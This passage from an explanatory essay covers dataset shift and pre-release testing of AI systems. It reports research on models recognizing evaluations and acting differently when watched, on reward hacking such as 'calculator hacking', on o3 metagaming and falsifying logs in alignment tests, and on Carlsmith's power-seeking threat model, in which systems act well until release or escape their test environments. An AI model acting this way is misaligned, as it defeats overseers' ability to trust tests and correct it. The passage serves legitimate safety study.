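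Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute, but a model could give the same harmful information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a telltale word. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would pick power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small sample had made the unwanted option the more likely choice, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

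All this assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave distribution shift to later work. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

If the density ratio is at most B, meaning that no kind of prompt becomes more than B times as common, then prompts above any given level of danger also become at most B times as common. A developer can allow for this by reading the line at B times the planned number of prompts. In the example above, allowing for a ratio of 10 would raise the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.2% to 1.7%. As with the clean test, the line does not apply to kinds of prompt that the sample could not have contained.

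### Test designs that anticipate shift

A better test can lower each part of the bound, and often more cheaply than a larger one.

Testing on later data, as in the back-tests described earlier, brings the test distribution closer to the one in use. It also catches any concept shift that has already happened, provided the test labels are current. The test data should be newer than the training data by at least as long as the model will run before its next update. The drawback is that the developer has to keep the newest data out of training. If the developer then retrains on all the data before release, the released model is not the one that passed. The test also covers only one period, so a test on the years just before the Boston hospital changed its record system would not have revealed what followed.

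For a model that will be used at new hospitals or companies, the number of held-out sites matters more than the number of cases. If a model does well at all of k sites chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of sites where it would do badly is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). This bound is 45% after five sites and 26% after ten, and getting it down to 5% takes 59 sites. Extra cases at the same five sites make the result at each site more reliable but don't lower the 45% bound. Very few of the studies covered so far had close to 59 sites.

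Stress tests use deliberately rare or difficult cases. In mechanical engineering, passing one is evidence that a structure will withstand normal conditions, because a beam that holds a double load will hold a normal one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this inference does not hold for software, since software fails under particular combinations of events and not from too much of some identifiable stress. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find faults. For example, a model that copes with blurred photographs may still fail on clear photographs of a new kind.

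Extra test cases of a rare kind are useful evidence when that kind may become common. In the example of children's medicines, adding 570 ordinary questions on that subject would bring their number to 600 and lower the bound from 2% back to 0.1%. Reaching the same bound by adding random cases would take 57,000. Thirty cases of the untested kind that makes up 1% of use would cover that part of use as well. Bishop and Povyakalo found a similar effect in their example with five kinds of emergency. Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind reduced the bound after the shift from 4.0% to 0.22%, and adding 300 of every kind kept it at 0.1% whichever kind became more common, by up to ten percentage points. Adding such cases probably gives the most improvement for the effort of any change to a pre-release test, but it works only for shifts that somebody has thought of.

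Testers need less foresight if they run the model silently beside the existing process, because the inputs come from real use. Three thousand cases without an error then put an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate, with no multiplier, for as long as use stays as it was during the trial. Someone still has to establish the right answer in each case. If staff check only the cases where the model and the existing process disagree, they will miss every mistake that both make. Silent running works better for systems whose outputs don't affect their later inputs. A model that reads X-rays receives the same images whether or not anyone looks at its answers. A car that only records what it would have done never encounters the situations its steering would have created, and a silent chatbot never receives the follow-up questions its answers would have prompted.

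Staged release lets the system act, but for few people at first. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) studies how operation without mishaps can build confidence in autonomous vehicles, modelling operation as independent trials with a constant chance of a mishap. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how large the stages should be. After a mishap-free start, a stage one-tenth as long as all previous operation has a 91% chance of being mishap-free too. The chance falls to 50% for a stage as long as all previous operation, and to 9% for one ten times as long. These figures are pessimistic if there are other good reasons to trust the system, but they still suggest that a clean record with 1,000 invited users gives little assurance for a jump straight to a million.

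Early users may also differ from later ones, in which case the data shifts between stages, as happened with the suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt.

Staging a release limits how many people a failure can affect before someone notices, but only if the developer can stop or reverse the release. It does not make failures rarer. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive as far in six weeks as 100 cars could in more than 12 years, and called widespread deployment the true test. If the 10,000 cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, about three people would die during those six weeks.

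### Rules for the time after release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that regulation would have to adapt as driverless cars developed, because some uncertainty would remain no matter how well companies tested them. American and European rules for other AI systems now differ in how they cover the period after release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for future changes to AI software by submitting a plan, which it reviews with the application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again each time. Other changes may still need a new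 application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The FDA published the first final version of this guidance on 4 December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). It published a later version on 18 August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens says that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

A plan of this kind makes it easier to repair a decayed model, since the manufacturer no longer has to choose between filing a new application and leaving the model alone. The plan is optional and does not create a general duty to look for decay. Much also depends on its validation method, because a retrained model is statistically a new system. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software repairs, any of which can introduce a new fault. If the plan requires 300 clean cases after each update,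 the bound on the updated model's failure rate is 1%, however many cases earlier versions passed.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to systematically track performance in use, collect data on real operation and feed the results into their risk management, according to Agent Liability EU's summary, *EU AI Act · Article 72*. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents.

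The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under certain EU safety laws (Annex I, Section A). This fits the postponement only if the regulation treats these duties separately from the rest, so the date for these products is less certain than the general postponement.

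The details of monitoring are also undecided. The European Commission had proposed dropping a prescribed common plan for monitoring, according to a Council of the EU document. The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. It will matter a lot whether that guidance recommends that providers collect correct answers as well as inputs and outputs.

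## General-purpose AI: behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Most of the studies described so far measure the average error of a model with one narrow task, such as predicting sepsis. Someone deciding whether to release a general-purpose AI system also needs to know how it will behave when users can type almost anything. The acts that matter most, such as deleting a company's records or deceiving the people who oversee the system, may be too rare to affect an average score.

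A loss of accuracy does not determine the rate of harmful acts. A model can lose ten points of accuracy without doing anything dangerous, and a system with a perfect average score can still do something disastrous once in a million tasks. The reasoning about coverage does apply to harmful acts, because the bound in the previous section holds for any kind of failure. It weakens in the same way when inputs in use differ from those in the test.

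### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

After a shift, an agent (a system that takes a series of actions) can fail by losing its skill, or by keeping its skill but using it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of the second kind of failure, goal misgeneralization, in simple video games.

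In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still dodged the enemies and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

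The agent still picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in about 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. That small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

This is covariate shift because the right move in any given picture is unchanged, but training included no pictures with the coin elsewhere. Testing the agent on 60 levels with the coin in a random place would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but somebody would have had to think of moving the coin. Testing it on 3,000 more levels of the old kind would not have revealed the problem.

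Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The agent earns little of the intended reward, and its moves are more probable if it is maximizing some reward, which need not be the one it was trained on, than if it is following an arbitrary rule with no goal. They consider this failure more dangerous than a loss of skill, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

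More varied training can correct the goal an agent learns. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level. In a maze game, however, the agent kept heading for the usual corner unless the reward had been placed across quite a large area during training.

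Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved its results, but when requests were triggered by the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. The internal state apparently did not represent the coin, so a coin in a new place was not detected as unfamiliar. An alarm that monitors a model's features can likewise miss a shift if those features do not represent what has changed.

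The closest research on language models concerns specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in its instructions or scoring. The CoinRun agent's fault was different, because its reward was correct. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited such flaws slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect varied a lot in size between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a related fault, which the company calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Like the CoinRun agent, it was competent at the wrong thing, but OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning that training may have rewarded it.

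### Tests that a model can recognize

A language model may be able to detect from its input that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a sepsis model responds in the same way to the same record in a test and on a ward. Researchers call this ability to detect tests "evaluation awareness", a term that need not imply consciousness. The theory section described how to measure the distance between two sets of inputs by training a classifier to tell them apart. Here the language model itself can act as the classifier, by telling test inputs from those it receives in use.

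In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. They report that in 2025 Needham and colleagues measured an AUROC of up to 0.83 across nine models, and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between their results does not show a trend.

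Some of this ability may come from accidental features of the transcripts. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in the judgements. Agentic transcripts were also more common among the examples of real use, so a judge that labelled every agentic transcript as real and every other transcript as a test would score about 0.60. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided the model answers honestly.

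Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared tests with actual ChatGPT traffic, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also used monitors to check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee its actions).

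| | Conventional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| Remarks about being in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The labels seemed to be based largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Li and colleagues' transcripts probably had fewer such signs, which would explain why the models they tested did worse.

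Recognition could greatly weaken the evidence from a clean test. A model might misbehave only in conversations that it would label as real. On these figures, such conversations make up at most 1.1% of the test but 94.6% of use, so the density ratio is at least 86. After 3,000 test cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in use would then be about 8.6% instead of 0.1%. If the model labels every test case correctly, the test provides no bound. This is a worst case, since a model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so while working on the task, or may recognize it and behave no differently.

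### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied how recognizing a test affects a model's behaviour. Two of the researchers, Schoen and Nitishinskaya, summarized the relevant results in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and this affected how often it misbehaved. Such remarks became more common during a stage of training that rewarded the model for solving hard problems, before any safety training. Their rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, although the model had not trained on such tests, and stayed at zero in tests of ability.

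In one of the alignment tests, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Over this stage of training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly in that test, but not in a second version where a score below the threshold would block deployment. So the amount of such reasoning depended on whether the model had something to gain from a poor score, not just on whether it could recognize a test.

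Later training, which included alignment training, had opposite effects in two tests. In the test with the blocking threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the other test, where a strong instruction to pursue a goal gave the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had simply stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

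Their results suggest a parallel with CoinRun. In training, acting well and doing whatever the grader rewards earn the same score, just as going to the coin and going right did. The two could differ in use, where the model may conclude that nobody is checking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise this possibility but do not report that it has happened. They found few cases of metagaming in real traffic, and none in which the model showed awareness of being in deployment.

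Other evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested. In some cases, this made misaligned actions more likely. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such remarks have limited effect on behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how models respond to requests when they appear to be observed and when they do not. Only 5 of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1%. These small differences are reassuring about common behaviour, but a difference far below 1% could include every serious act that a developer is worried about.

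A model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its output, so counting such mentions underestimates how often recognition occurs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to its code in tests but not in use. They can then look for type hints in cases where the model's output never mentions a test. Altering the model's internal activity to resemble deployment reduced its use of type hints. The method can therefore detect and weaken a difference in behaviour that researchers trained into a model, though this may be easier than finding one that arose by itself.

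Models' recognition of tests already affects what evaluators are willing to conclude. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends that evaluators narrow their safety claims when there is evidence that a model behaves differently in tests. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), human raters gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average awareness score of 0.62 out of 1 in the original tests and 0.26 in more realistic ones, though the second average comes from only three transcripts.

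### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues avoid most signs of a test by using real conversations. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. These rates serve as the forecast for the released model, and after release the same grader measures the rates in real traffic.

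The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the post-release rates, although they had updated their method since the release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

The method correctly predicted whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. Most of the method's forecasts of the rates were within a factor of two to five of the true values.

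For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was not more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, which contradicted one of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so the method is most useful as a warning of large changes.

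The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error came mainly from the artificial environment, not from a change in what users asked. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which removed the difference in conversations but kept the simulated environment. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In ordinary chat, then, the shift in inputs from one release to the next affected these rates modestly.

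The study behind that result left out business accounts, programming traffic and conversations with attached files. Agentic tasks are harder to simulate because each action depends on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other aids. This shows that the simulated sessions looked real to one model, but it does not show that forecasts based on them would be accurate.

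Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of misalignment rates were typically within a factor of about three of the true rates, despite the age of the data. But for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

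Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model found fault with their replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). Everyday conversations might therefore reveal a general tendency that also governs serious acts. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults such as invented facts, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious acts.

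A simulation of this kind can reveal only failures that occur in its sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would average about one a day. OpenAI says it has used the method to inform decisions about deployment, but Williams and colleagues still recommend other tests for rare catastrophes.

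### The inputs a system in fact receives

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the argument for the most serious version of this problem, in which AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He thought this outcome about 5% likely in 2021 and over 10% likely a year later. He focuses on highly capable systems that make plans and understand what power over people would let them do. Because power helps with almost any objective, he expects such a system to tend to seek it if its objectives are faulty.

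Carlsmith distinguishes two standards of safety. Under the stricter one, no physically possible input would lead the system, through a fault in its objectives, to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. The weaker one, which he calls practical alignment, requires this only for inputs the system "will in fact receive". Designers can therefore work towards practical alignment by making the system behave well on more inputs or by restricting the inputs that reach it.

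The practical standard is still very demanding, because it allows no failures. If each input has an independent chance q of triggering a harmful act, a system that receives N inputs meets the standard with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. With a billion inputs and a one-in-a-billion chance for each, that probability is 37%. A test of a million cases with no failures gives an upper bound on q of three in a million. Even if the test matched real use perfectly, that bound would allow 3,000 harmful acts in a billion inputs.

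Dataset shift further weakens the test as evidence. Carlsmith says that closely matching the inputs before and after release is very hard, and perhaps impossible. The world changes, partly because of the system's own actions. Release also gives the system more influence than it had in testing, and a sufficiently capable system might recognize this. If its objectives are faulty, it may have a reason to behave well until it is released.

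He cites a simple case in which selection alone produced this pattern. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced, so his program tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test. When Ofria randomized the test's inputs, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

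Carlsmith's last consideration is how much harm a mistake could do. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by learning from crashes, each of which did limited damage. A system that seeks power may copy itself and become harder to stop, like an escaped virus, so engineers have less room for trial and error.

### Three replies

Broad training reduces the risk from unfamiliar inputs more than the risk from a model that can recognize its test. General-purpose models train on such varied data that few inputs in use may be really new to them, and several findings support this. Broad pretraining made some image models more robust, placing a few coins at random in training corrected the CoinRun agent's goal, and changes in ordinary chat traffic between releases had little effect on OpenAI's forecasts. But those forecasts concerned fairly common faults in chat, and Williams and colleagues warn against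 assuming that they would hold up if a model gained new abilities to act. Varied training also doesn't remove the difference between test and use, and may make it easier to recognize. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations, acquired in training, may make models behave more safely when tested.

Another reply is that errors are not misaligned aims, a distinction Carlsmith himself draws. A system that tries to make money on the stock market and picks the wrong shares has made an error, whereas one that steals from its owner has the wrong aim. Nearly all the evidence in the earlier sections concerns errors. The reply is correct that a sepsis model's loss of accuracy after a hospital changes its records is no evidence that a capable system would start to seek power.

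However, it does not show that aims are stable under shift. CoinRun is a very simple counterexample, and even there it is debatable whether an agent with no internal representation of the coin has the wrong aim or just fails to notice coins. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found the evidence of power-seeking in AI systems weak at the time, with no convincing examples outside toy settings, and noted that failures of skill can be hard to distinguish from failures of goals. The metagaming results are more recent but also ambiguous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found misaligned actions in tests designed to provoke them, but no sign that the model had taken on a malicious character. The probability of harmful aims after a shift therefore remains largely unknown, even for a model that is still accurate.

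The third reply is that developers can release a system gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so the test before release need not be conclusive. Gradual release works well for faults that are fairly common, visible and limited in their effects. The forecast for calculator hacking was badly wrong, but measurement after release revealed the true rate, and nothing irreversible had happened.

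Gradual release helps with the failures that worry Carlsmith only if the system misbehaves early and people can still stop it. A system that behaves well while it has little influence would pass each early stage for the same reason it passed the test. Developers can make this less likely by limiting what the system can do at each stage, for example by withholding internet access, and Carlsmith considers such restrictions useful. He adds that the restrictions have to keep up with the system's abilities, and that competition and profit give companies reasons to remove them. A system might also cause harm before any release by breaking out of the environment where its developers are training or testing it.
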